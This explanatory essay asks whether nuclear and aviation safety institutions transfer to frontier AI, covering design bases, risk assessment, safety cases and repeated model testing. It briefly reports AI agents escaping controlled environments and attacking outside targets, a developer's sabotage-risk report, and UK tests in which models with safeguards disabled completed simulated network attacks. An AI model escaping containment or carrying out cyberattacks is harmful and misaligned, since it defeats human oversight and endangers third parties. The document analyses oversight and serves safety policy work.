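# Why safety institutions built for stable technologies may not transfer to advancing AI

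## What do safety institutions in nuclear power and aviation take for granted?

In nuclear power, civil aviation and banking, a serious failure can kill many people or wreck an economy, but years or decades may pass between such failures. During the twentieth century, governments and companies built permanent bodies and rules to manage this risk, including licensing offices, inspectors, reporting schemes and accident investigators. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and AI company employees have proposed similar arrangements for the most capable AI systems. Specialists disagree about whether these would work, mainly because AI changes much faster than reactors or airliners do and outsiders can see less of it.

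Safety institutions in nuclear power and aviation are designed to keep people from losing sight of rare accidents. An inspection programme costs money every year, but the accident it prevents never appears in anyone's accounts. After years without an accident, inspections that find nothing start to look wasteful, experienced staff retire, and managers move the money to something more pressing. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. A *vigilance institution* is a standing body or rule meant to keep attention on a rare, severe risk when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. The term excludes a commission of inquiry that reports after a disaster and then disbands.

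Institutions meant to maintain vigilance come under the same pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, introduced its present inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process, in 2000. The baseline programme, which every plant receives regardless of performance, then took an estimated 2,165 hours per site each year. By the NRC's later count it still took about 2,000, a fall of less than 8%. In March 2026 the NRC announced changes that it expected to cut baseline hours by 38%, which would leave roughly 1,240, and it cited the plants' "consistently strong performance".

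Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dropped five inspection procedures that had not identified many performance issues and moved their most important requirements into other procedures. American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* quotes the agency's explanation that some areas took up a lot of inspection and produced "very few findings or safety benefits". The agency may be right, but a low number of findings doesn't show whether plants would do well without an inspection or do well because of it.

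Forgetting alone does not explain all this. A presidential order led to a general rewrite of the NRC's rules, and the agency's direction to its staff describes a shift in resources "from oversight to licensing" at a time when the federal government wants more reactors. The NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 study by GAO, Congress's audit office. In a letter that month, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the cumulative effects of its reforms on safety.

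The NRC had also made an earlier round of cuts. It once required each site to have one more inspector than it had reactors, but by June 2001 it had dropped that rule for plants with several reactors, on the ground that safety had improved. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that 102 of the country's 111 reactors had operated outside the safety parameters in their licences at some point between October 1996 and May 1999. After both rounds of cuts, the NRC still keeps two inspectors at every operating plant.

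### What the institutions do

Before a US reactor may run, its operator must file a long document describing the plant and the events it must withstand (the "design basis"). The regulator checks the analysis, and the licence then requires the operator to keep to what the document describes. Aircraft certification is similar. The regulator approves a type of aeroplane, and every aeroplane of that type must match the approved design.

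Inspectors check whether a plant still matches its documentation. Resident inspectors, who are based at US nuclear plants, visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch repairs and tests, ask employees about safety concerns, and confirm that the company has fixed the problems it found. The NRC had about 150 of them in December 2022. They may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees because friendships would make them less effective inspectors.

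In the 1970s, before this arrangement was in place, inspectors travelled from regional offices and had little time on site, so the NRC had to place "considerable confidence in records", according to a staff paper for the commissioners. A two-year trial that began in 1974 stationed two inspectors near two sites each. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that there were twenty resident inspectors in 1978 and that, after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, every operating site had inspectors by 1981.

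Confidential reporting picks up hazards that inspectors miss. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped after making the same mistake on the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, provides one. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA staff remove the names and pass on the hazard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

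When an accident happens, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates it. The board establishes a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot write or enforce rules. US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because an investigation may well have to criticise the FAA, which belongs to that department, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control.

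These functions also exist outside nuclear power and aviation. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared those two industries with food and pharmaceuticals and found much the same structure in all four. A government agency defines how much risk is acceptable, the company usually tests its product for predefined conditions, and government or third-party inspectors check at the start and repeatedly afterwards. But in AI, Özcan found that companies mainly govern themselves and that government oversight relies mostly on voluntary commitments.

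### Some terms from AI

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers create it through *training*, in which computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the outputs score better on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks. Engineers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so they find out much of what it can do only after training. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, and a *developer* is a company that trains frontier models. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside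 the company, before or without public release. In the AI setting, an *inspector* is any outside person or body, public or private, that checks a developer's safety.

### Four shared assumptions

All this machinery rests on conditions that people in nuclear power and aviation rarely need to spell out.

One assumption is that the regulated object has a fixed description. A licence is useful only if someone can describe the object and the conditions it will face, and if that description is still accurate a year later. A reactor suits this well because it has drawings and pumps with rated flows, which an inspector can check against the equipment. With AI, it is not obvious what the object is. Other companies build products on top of a developer's model, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) points out that many risks come from how a specific system functions in its setting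 rather than from the underlying model's abilities. A description of the model alone would leave those risks out.

Safety institutions also need experience to accumulate. A pilot's report about a confusing approach chart is valuable because other crews will fly the same approach next week, in aircraft that handle the same way. *Operating experience*, the record of how a system has behaved in use, is a guide to the future only to the extent that the system stays the same. The NRC's 2026 cut also depends on this, because good performance over recent years is a reason to inspect less only if the plants and the way they are run stay much the same in the coming years.

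The reporting and investigating bodies also depend on people recognising an incident and on word of it reaching the authorities. A crash leaves wreckage, and an unplanned reactor shutdown shows on the instruments in a control room whose logbook an NRC inspector reads. Even the small errors that pilots report can be judged against a clear standard, since a pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude knows what that altitude was.

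Last, inspectors must be able to see and understand what they inspect. In an early report to Congress, the NRC stressed that a resident inspector works without an escort and retrieves documents without help. Congress had asked for the report because it worried that one person might lack the technical breadth to oversee a whole plant, and that daily contact with the company's staff might wear down that person's objectivity. The agency addressed the first worry by using residents as generalists and specialist inspectors for particular subjects. It could staff this system because people outside the operating company understand reactors. Some residents come from the US Navy's nuclear programme and others from elsewhere in the industry, and the NRC trains them further on the specific reactor technology they will inspect.

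Each institution depends on some of these conditions more than others. Licensing depends most on a fixed description of the system, whereas accident investigators can work without an accurate description written beforehand, because they reconstruct what happened from recorders and debris. A confidential reporting scheme hardly needs inspectors, since the people reporting already understand the system. So if frontier AI fails to meet one of these conditions, some institutions will be weakened more than others.

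### The argument against transfer

Put as a chain of premises, the case against copying these institutions runs as follows.

1. Licensing, inspection, confidential reporting and independent investigation keep rare disasters in check in nuclear power and aviation because the object has a fixed description, experience with it accumulates, incidents are recognisable and reach the authorities, and inspectors can see and understand what they inspect.
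2. A frontier model has no lasting description. Abilities at the frontier change within months, and developers discover some of them only after training.
3. Experience with one model says little about the next.
4. Many AI incidents are ambiguous or private, so the authorities do not learn of them.
5. Developers know more about their models than inspectors do, and inspectors cannot close the gap.
6. Where these conditions are missing, the institutions do not work.

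Conclusion: copies of these institutions will not keep attention on the rare, severe risks of frontier AI.

Premises 2 to 5 are claims of fact, and each could be true to a greater or lesser degree. Premise 6 tends to be overlooked. Four conditions can help an institution succeed without all being necessary, and the history of resident inspection gives a reason to doubt that they all are. Until the late 1970s, NRC inspectors saw little of the plants they were responsible for. The agency then stationed inspectors at the plants, so it partly created at least one of the conditions itself, over several years and partly in response to a major accident.

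The argument also supports two conclusions of very different strength, which public discussion often conflates. The stronger is that copies of these institutions will fail for AI. This follows only if the missing conditions are necessary and nobody can create them or find a substitute. The weaker is that the copies need redesign, which requires only a real shortfall in one condition that matters to one function. Almost anyone who compares the two technologies will accept the weaker conclusion, and it is enough to imply that a legislature should not reuse a nuclear statute for AI with only the terms changed.

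Much therefore depends on whether a difference comes from the technology itself or from current arrangements. Whether AI incidents stay private is largely a matter of law and contract, and a legislature can require reports. But if a model's abilities come to light only after training, that results from how developers build models, and no statute will change it. Differences of this second kind best support the strong conclusion. Its defenders also worry that a failed copy could do harm. A licence based on an outdated description would still reassure the public and politicians, and people who believe somebody is watching tend to watch less themselves. Nobody yet knows how large that effect would be for AI.

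### Who holds which view

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the broadest survey of the academic work, reviewing 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the years around the first atomic bomb, deterrence between great powers, international agencies, and domestic safety regulation. Only the works on domestic regulation, about seven of them, deal with institutions like those described above. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic". These works favor the nuclear rule that a company must show in advance that its risks stay below a set level, an outside body with a clear mandate, and incident reporting like that in aviation and nuclear power. Ortega, whose work is in this group, recommends that developers settle in advance which events they will have to report, which suggests that AI does not yet have a reliable category of reportable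 incident.

They are optimistic about adapting the models, not copying them. The changes Hatz lists include mathematical verification of software where feasible, and a split in which private auditors check a company's governance and security under public supervision while a public body runs the evaluations that matter most for safety. They therefore accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. The literature also provides little evidence that the adapted versions would work, because it consists of proposals by analogy, not studies of an AI regulator in operation. The selection of works also favors optimism, because the review excluded those that made no recommendations for AI governance, including any that only argued the comparison was useless.

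Across all 43, the differences that authors raise most often are the intangibility of AI software, the speed of AI progress, the leading role of private companies, the difficulty of verification, and the lack of agreement about the risks. Speed affects the premises about a fixed description and accumulated experience, while the difficulty of verification affects the premise about what inspectors can see. None of the six premises covers disagreement about the risks, which may determine whether anyone builds the institutions at all. After Hiroshima, governments did not need persuading that the bomb was dangerous. Hatz still considers the comparison useful, partly because it is worth learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

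Afina and Lewis (2023) were among the early sceptics, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House. People cite the title more widely than the argument allows. Afina and Lewis argued against modelling AI governance on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Those inspectors can detect tiny traces of plutonium or enriched uranium, but software leaves nothing comparable. This is a strong point about the difficulty of inspecting AI, but it concerns hidden weapons programmes and has little bearing on the safety of a known reactor or a known AI company. Afina and Lewis in fact recommended oversight modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. The FDA is also a vigilance institution, and it relies heavily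 on a fixed description of each product, since an approved drug remains the same molecule. They also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, a judgement that many people inside the industry now dispute.

David Robinson is one of those insiders. He led transparency work on the safety team at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and resigned in the autumn of 2026 with an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to Chen (2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Engadget), he wants releases of frontier models to involve "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". He was responding to a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped their controlled environments and attacked outside targets (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). Despite Engadget's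 headline, the passages quoted in the press are more about how a company should run itself than about regulators. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," Robinson wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Backup layers and slow planning inside a company do not require an inspector who understands the model, so most of the argument against transfer does not apply to this proposal. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

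In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion piece for Live Science, Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI firms are hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness pushes the others to follow and one firm's disaster would harm them all. Nuclear operators were in a similar position and managed to regulate themselves. Bhardwaj offers their example as a blueprint but also calls government regulation essential.

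The proposal that most closely copies nuclear and aviation regulation comes from the US congressman Ro Khanna (2026), who in September 2026 called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". The agency would certify before release that a model can be contained, including that it has a kill switch and needs human permission before rewriting itself. Releasing a model without the certificate would be a crime. Of all these schemes, Khanna's depends most on a description of the model that stays accurate, because the certificate would cover only the abilities that somebody found before release.

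## Can a system be licensed when its abilities are found only after training?

Reactor licences have a milder form of the weakness in Khanna's proposed certificate, because nobody can test a real plant against every accident. The NRC addresses this by holding each plant to its design basis. For a frontier model, it is hard to know what a design basis should include.

### From a broken pipe to a stopwatch

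US regulations define a plant's design basis more narrowly than the industry does in everyday use (eCFR, *§ 50.2 Definitions*). The legal definition covers the functions each part of the plant must perform and the values engineers chose as limits for its design. Some of those values come from accepted engineering practice, and others come from analysing a postulated accident, which engineers assume will happen, however unlikely it is.

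The classic postulated accident is a loss of coolant. In most reactors, water carries heat away from the fuel, which keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. eCFR's *§ 50.46 Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems* requires the operator to calculate the effects of pipe breaks of many sizes and in many places, up to the largest pipe in the cooling system breaking completely and spilling water from both ends. The safety function needed in such an accident is to get water back to the fuel fast enough.

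Emergency cooling is fast enough only if the calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the uranium, does not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). There are also limits on how much of the metal may oxidise and how much hydrogen it may give off, and the core must keep a shape that water can still cool. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria* (2026) describes the temperature and oxidation limits as proxies for that last requirement. Overheated tubes turn brittle, and if they shatter, the debris can block the water. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, lowered the limit from 2,300 °F in the early 1970s because of experiments on brittle zirconium, the main metal in the cladding. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the calculated peak for the worst break was 2,110 °F, 90 °F below the limit.

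The operator then has to turn the limit into requirements that someone can check. The NRC's basic requirements, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (copied by CustomsMobile), contain separate criteria for providing, inspecting and testing emergency cooling. The cooling pumps need electricity even if the grid has failed, so plants have diesel generators. According to *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the industry's trade association, NEI, a generator must start by itself on an accident signal, take on load within a set number of seconds, and keep its voltage at or above 75% of normal while the pumps and other equipment come on. An inspector can time a test start with a stopwatch. If the generator is slow, the operator can work out which accident the plant might not survive.

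The same rules keep the document current. An operator who finds an error that shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for redoing the analysis. The rules may soon change. In July, Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the agency had proposed a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing.

### Adding up the ways to fail

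A design basis sets out what a plant must withstand, but not how likely a disaster still is. Engineers estimate that likelihood with *probabilistic risk assessment*. They start with an event that could set off an accident, then map the sequences that could follow, with a branch for whether each safety system works or fails. To get the frequency of a sequence, they multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each outcome along the way. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core to get the plant's estimated frequency of core damage.

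Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The emergency pumps then fail to inject water 2 times in 1,000. If they succeed, the plant must later switch to recirculating the spilled water, and this step fails 1 time in 100.

| Branch | Calculation | Damaged cores per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks, pumps fail | 0.001 × 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| Pipe breaks, pumps work, recirculation fails | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.01 | about 0.00001 |
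| Total | | about 0.000012 |

That is roughly one damaged core in 83,000 years. The figure for the pumps comes from another calculation, called a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail only 0.04% of the time. The figure includes another 0.16% for causes that disable both at once, such as a technician making the same mistake on each.

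The arithmetic is easy, and most of the work is listing what can go wrong. The total leaves out any failure that nobody thought of. Suppose the engineers overlooked a flood that reaches the plant once in 1,000 years and knocks out the pumps and generators together, so that the core is certain to melt. Adding that branch makes the total about 84 times higher, even though every figure in the original table was right.

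US regulators use this method alongside fixed postulated accidents. NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005) proposed letting operators choose a risk-informed alternative to the loss-of-coolant analysis. Newer reactor rules, whose terms are defined in eCFR's *§ 53.020 Definitions*, classify some event sequences by whether engineers expect them during a plant's life. Engineers must be able to name the events before they can use either approach.

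### Where the method breaks for a general-purpose model

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) examined the usual process for assuring safety-critical systems, such as flight controls, and asked which parts would still work for AI. Both have worked on the assurance of such systems for decades. In their simplified account, engineers describe the system's environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product meets the requirements, and put together an argument that the whole system is safe.

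Bloomfield and Rushby think specification and verification are hard for anything that relies on machine learning, because engineers don't know in detail how the system will operate in a given case. They think the five earlier steps are also hard for general-purpose models, because nobody knows what product the model will end up in or what will surround it. The only remaining step is the final argument, which is supposed to rest on the other seven.

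The specification is missing because of how developers make models. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A reactor engineer can use the drawings to list every pipe that might break. A developer has an equally complete record of the numbers inside a model, but can't yet use them to work out what the model can do.

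An open range of uses makes it hard to choose the postulated events. Reactor engineers can cover an endless variety of pipe breaks because breaks can be ordered by size. They analyse a range that includes the largest pipe, look for the worst result, and can be fairly confident about the cases in between. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can draw up a set of events for AI with adequate coverage. One reason, which I add to their account as an illustration, is that a model's uses don't fall on a single scale from mild to severe. A model that safely refuses the most dangerous chemistry question may still delete a company's files when someone asks it to tidy a folder.

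Acceptance limits are also harder to justify for AI. The 2,200 °F limit for nuclear fuel cladding rests on experiments that show what happens to the metal when it gets hot. AI developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, but linking a test score to actual harm depends much more on expert judgement.

Failure rates are harder to use in risk assessment for AI than for hardware. Pumps wear out more or less at random, so the records of many similar pumps yield a usable rate. Software fails the same way whenever the same conditions recur, so Khlaaf considers fault trees and similar hardware techniques unsuitable for AI. A model's failure rate also depends on what people type into it. If one request in a million gets past the safeguards, the rate is tiny for ordinary users, but an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly.

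### What testing can establish

Without a specification, developers have to find out what a model does by testing it. A good score on a single try can mislead them. If a model gets a certain kind of task right 97% of the time, independently on each try, it will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. A licence requires consistent performance, and nobody would accept a diesel generator after seeing it start only once.

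Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A single success matters more than consistency, so a model that breaks into a network only once in ten attempts still has a dangerous ability. A tester who tries only twice will probably see two failures. After the model's release, someone may also find a better way to prompt it or connect it to better tools, and so bring out abilities that the tests missed.

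Testing alone would take far too long to show that a system's most serious failures are rare enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, as an example of the rate that extreme risks demand. Aircraft makers rely instead on understanding how the system works, cautious design and a lot of checking. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the methods available for AI, such as random testing and red-teaming (having people try to provoke bad behaviour), deliver "very low confidence".

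*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that an October 2026 rule lets companies support a licence application with test data from government demonstration reactors, provided they identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. An AI developer could list the changes it made in training a new model, but it would still have to test the model to learn what those changes had done.

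### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers write one before major decisions, such as a release, and have it reviewed independently. Safety cases became popular in other industries after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics complained that companies were following design rules without thinking hard about whether their systems were safe. The reviewer of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the company's argument shows otherwise.

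This could replace part of what a design basis does. The regulator would no longer need to know in advance which events matter for each new model, because the developer would have to identify them and defend the choice. Buhl and colleagues see this flexibility as a major advantage when the technology changes quickly.

One example of a safety case covers a model available to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. Experts would agree on which abilities would be dangerous, and tests would show that the model lacked them. The example also allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, after which the developer would need a new safety case.

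Buhl and colleagues presented this only as an illustration and did not claim it would be sufficient. Its test results and expert opinion can support the claim that a model failed at certain tasks under certain conditions, but it is hard to see how they could support an objective stated as a figure like one in ten million. A nuclear engineer would get such a figure from a risk assessment, which again requires a list of the ways the system can fail. In a safety case, the developer has to write that list, and the reviewer may also miss any hazard the developer leaves out.

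Bloomfield and Rushby helped introduce structured safety cases and still recommend them, so their doubts carry some weight. They find that people in AI often use the method with too little scepticism, and they name complacency and confirmation bias as its main hazards. They propose writing doubts into the argument as explicit claims, each of which the developer must refute or accept as a remaining risk. They also want theories that connect "something measured to something useful". For AI, such a theory would justify concluding from a model's failure on a test that it cannot do the same thing in the world, but none existed when they wrote.

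There is also little evidence that safety cases work in general, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, though they note that most practitioners consider them effective. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) cite attempts to write safety cases for AI in safety-critical industries, but these dealt with hypothetical systems. They expect the certainty that nuclear applications require to be a challenge for the method.

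Developers have since begun to publish arguments of this kind. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude models was very low, and the outside evaluator METR reviewed it. The simplest argument is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but after the attacks by escaped AI agents in the summer of 2026, a developer could hardly argue that frontier models in general are incapable of cyberattacks. Buhl and colleagues had expected developers to eventually need to argue that their safeguards work, or that a model will not use its dangerous abilities. They added that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for much more capable systems.

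### Licensing the use instead of the model

Perhaps a general-purpose model is the wrong thing to license. Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, argued that assessing such a model for every conceivable task is intractable and that nobody in an established safety field would attempt it. Aviation regulators certify one aircraft design at a time and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

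Khlaaf's alternative comes from self-driving cars, where engineers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. She proposed describing AI systems similarly, by their field of application, their users, the data and software involved, and the people whom a failure might affect. Assessors would then look for hazards within those limits and repeat the work for each intended use. Trail of Bits (2023) made the same argument in a submission to the US government, saying that there can be no AI accountability or regulation without a defined context.

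In a magazine article later that year, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) wrote that nuclear-level methods already exist for the hardware, software and data that make up AI systems, and that developers could adopt them for high-risk applications at any time. But she opposed a general licensing scheme for AI because she thought it would cover ordinary software and restrict basic tools to a privileged few.

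This is a good answer for many uses. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records can say who will use it and what a bad summary might lead to, and it can require a doctor to check the result. The surrounding system can also make up for weaknesses in the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a "guard", a simpler and more trustworthy component that checks the main one. A guard makes sense where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Operators similarly watch a reactor core through a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without tracking everything inside it.

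Licensing only particular uses does less to address what happens inside the model. Khlaaf accepts that many techniques for building confidence in ordinary software, including formal verification, do not yet carry over to machine learning. Limits on use also do little about someone who ignores them and uses a general-purpose model to attack a power company, or about an agent that breaks out of its test environment. Both cases fall outside every approved domain, and both are the kind of rare, severe risk that a vigilance institution exists to watch. Khlaaf would probably object to that emphasis. In 2023 she regarded extinction risk from AI as hypothetical and argued that regulators should begin with small, present-day failures because these compound into large ones. She may be right about where to begin, but a regulator who licensed only particular uses would still need some other way to deal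 with the underlying model.

### The wave at Fukushima

Another reply is that reactors never had a complete description either. When the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan received its first permit in the 1960s, its design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The owner, TEPCO, raised the estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The waves on 11 March 2011 reached about 14 to 15 metres, and the ground around the four worst-hit reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled nearly all the emergency diesel generators or their electrical equipment, and three cores melted. Verma and Williams point out that engineers had settled the height of the seawall and the position of the generators before construction began.

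Incomplete lists of hazards are a common cause of disaster in aviation too. Bloomfield and Rushby report that failures of modern aircraft come from requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard, and never from failing to verify that the software met its requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

According to NRC's *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases*, the agency's inspections in the mid-1980s found that some operators had not kept up their design-basis records, and its staff had applied the definition of design bases inconsistently. Many operators then had to find or recreate missing documents, as NRC's *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide DG-1093* recounts. Licensing continued throughout, so it evidently doesn't need a perfect description of what is being licensed.

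But tsunamis were already on Fukushima's list of hazards. The estimated height was too low, and people had the means to correct it. In 2008, a TEPCO calculation drawing on a government earthquake study produced a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The company asked for further study and had not raised its defences when the tsunami struck. A frontier model may have an ability that nobody has thought to test for, in which case there is no estimate to correct.

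Reactor engineers can also rule out some dangers altogether from the design. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a civil reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not hold enough fissile material. Nobody can yet rule out a dangerous ability with the same confidence from the design of a general-purpose model. An incomplete design basis is therefore likely to leave out more for a model than for a reactor.

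Regulators found a way to prepare for events outside the list. In March 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to plan for extreme natural events beyond their design basis, and operators bought portable pumps and generators that they could connect if the installed ones failed. This equipment is useful whether a flood or an earthquake has cut the power. An AI developer could likewise rehearse cutting a model off from its tools and the internet without having to predict what the model will do. This only helps if someone notices the problem before the harm is irreversible, and a model doing something it shouldn't is much easier to overlook than a reactor that has lost all power.

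## How much does experience with one model say about the next?

Operating experience can make up for some of what a design basis leaves out. If engineers overlook a way for a valve to stick, they will probably discover it after years of running many such valves. Frontier models are described much less completely than reactors, so operating experience matters more for them. But developers replace their models within months, so most of the record soon describes older models.

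### How running time becomes evidence

Nuclear engineers count experience in reactor-years, so thirty reactors running for one year give thirty reactor-years. Adding them up makes sense only if the reactors are alike and run under similar conditions, because then each reactor's performance is evidence about the others. In late 2021 the French operator EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux 1 reactor. It checked the three other reactors of the same design and repaired all four.

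Flight hours work the same way, and regulators grant permissions based on them. A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine over an ocean has to fly a long way on the other. US certification rules let a manufacturer qualify an aircraft for such routes on its service record. The world fleet must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours with that combination of aircraft and engine, with few in-flight engine shutdowns. Fifty aircraft flying ten hours a day would reach that total in 250 days. The FAA may accept fewer hours if the manufacturer has relevant experience with another aircraft, but a significant part of the total must come from the new one.

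Aviation regulators apply some experience with one aircraft to another. They can judge how much applies because engineers can identify the parts and systems the two share.

Few AI models stay at the frontier for 250 days. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), and launched GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later.

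These dates limit how long a record can get, but they don't show how much changed between models. A new version number may mark a small adjustment, and developers sometimes change a model considerably without renaming it. Running the same test on successive models is a better way to find out what carries over.

### The British network tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the UK government, does this for hacking ability. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks on which a model attempts a complete attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimated that its 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised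 for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest one, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. A security firm helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

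| Network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

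The test conditions made the attack easier than a real one. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), notes that the results do not reflect what the public versions would do, because AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The results are evidence about the models' ability, which an inspector needs to know in case the safeguards fail or somebody steals the model.

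GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are the most useful part of the table for judging how well evidence transfers, because its successors attacked the same network. An inspector who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol could have correctly reported that OpenAI's model failed to break into a hardened network without human help, but the same report about GPT-6 Astra would have been false.

Tests by the security firm Irregular also found a jump, so it is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one network or its setup error. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported "clear limitations against hardened targets". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then compared the two models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so at least one reassuring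 finding about the older model also held for the newer one.

A finding about one version of a model also may not hold for a newer version with the same name. In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI later received a newer version, which completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

The people who built the tests did not expect this. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and NCSC titled a 2026 publication *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Evaluators also have less time to repeat tests on each new model. Independent evaluators once had about five weeks with a model before release, but one told Axios (*AI's alarming new skill*, 2026) that this had shrunk to as little as five days.

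### Warnings last longer than reassurance

Findings about what a model can do probably apply to its successors better than findings about what it can't do. Developers train each new model to be more capable, so if one model can break into a weakly defended network, later ones usually can too, but they may also be able to do things it couldn't. Experience with earlier models is therefore more reliable as a reason for caution than as a reason for an institution to relax its inspections.

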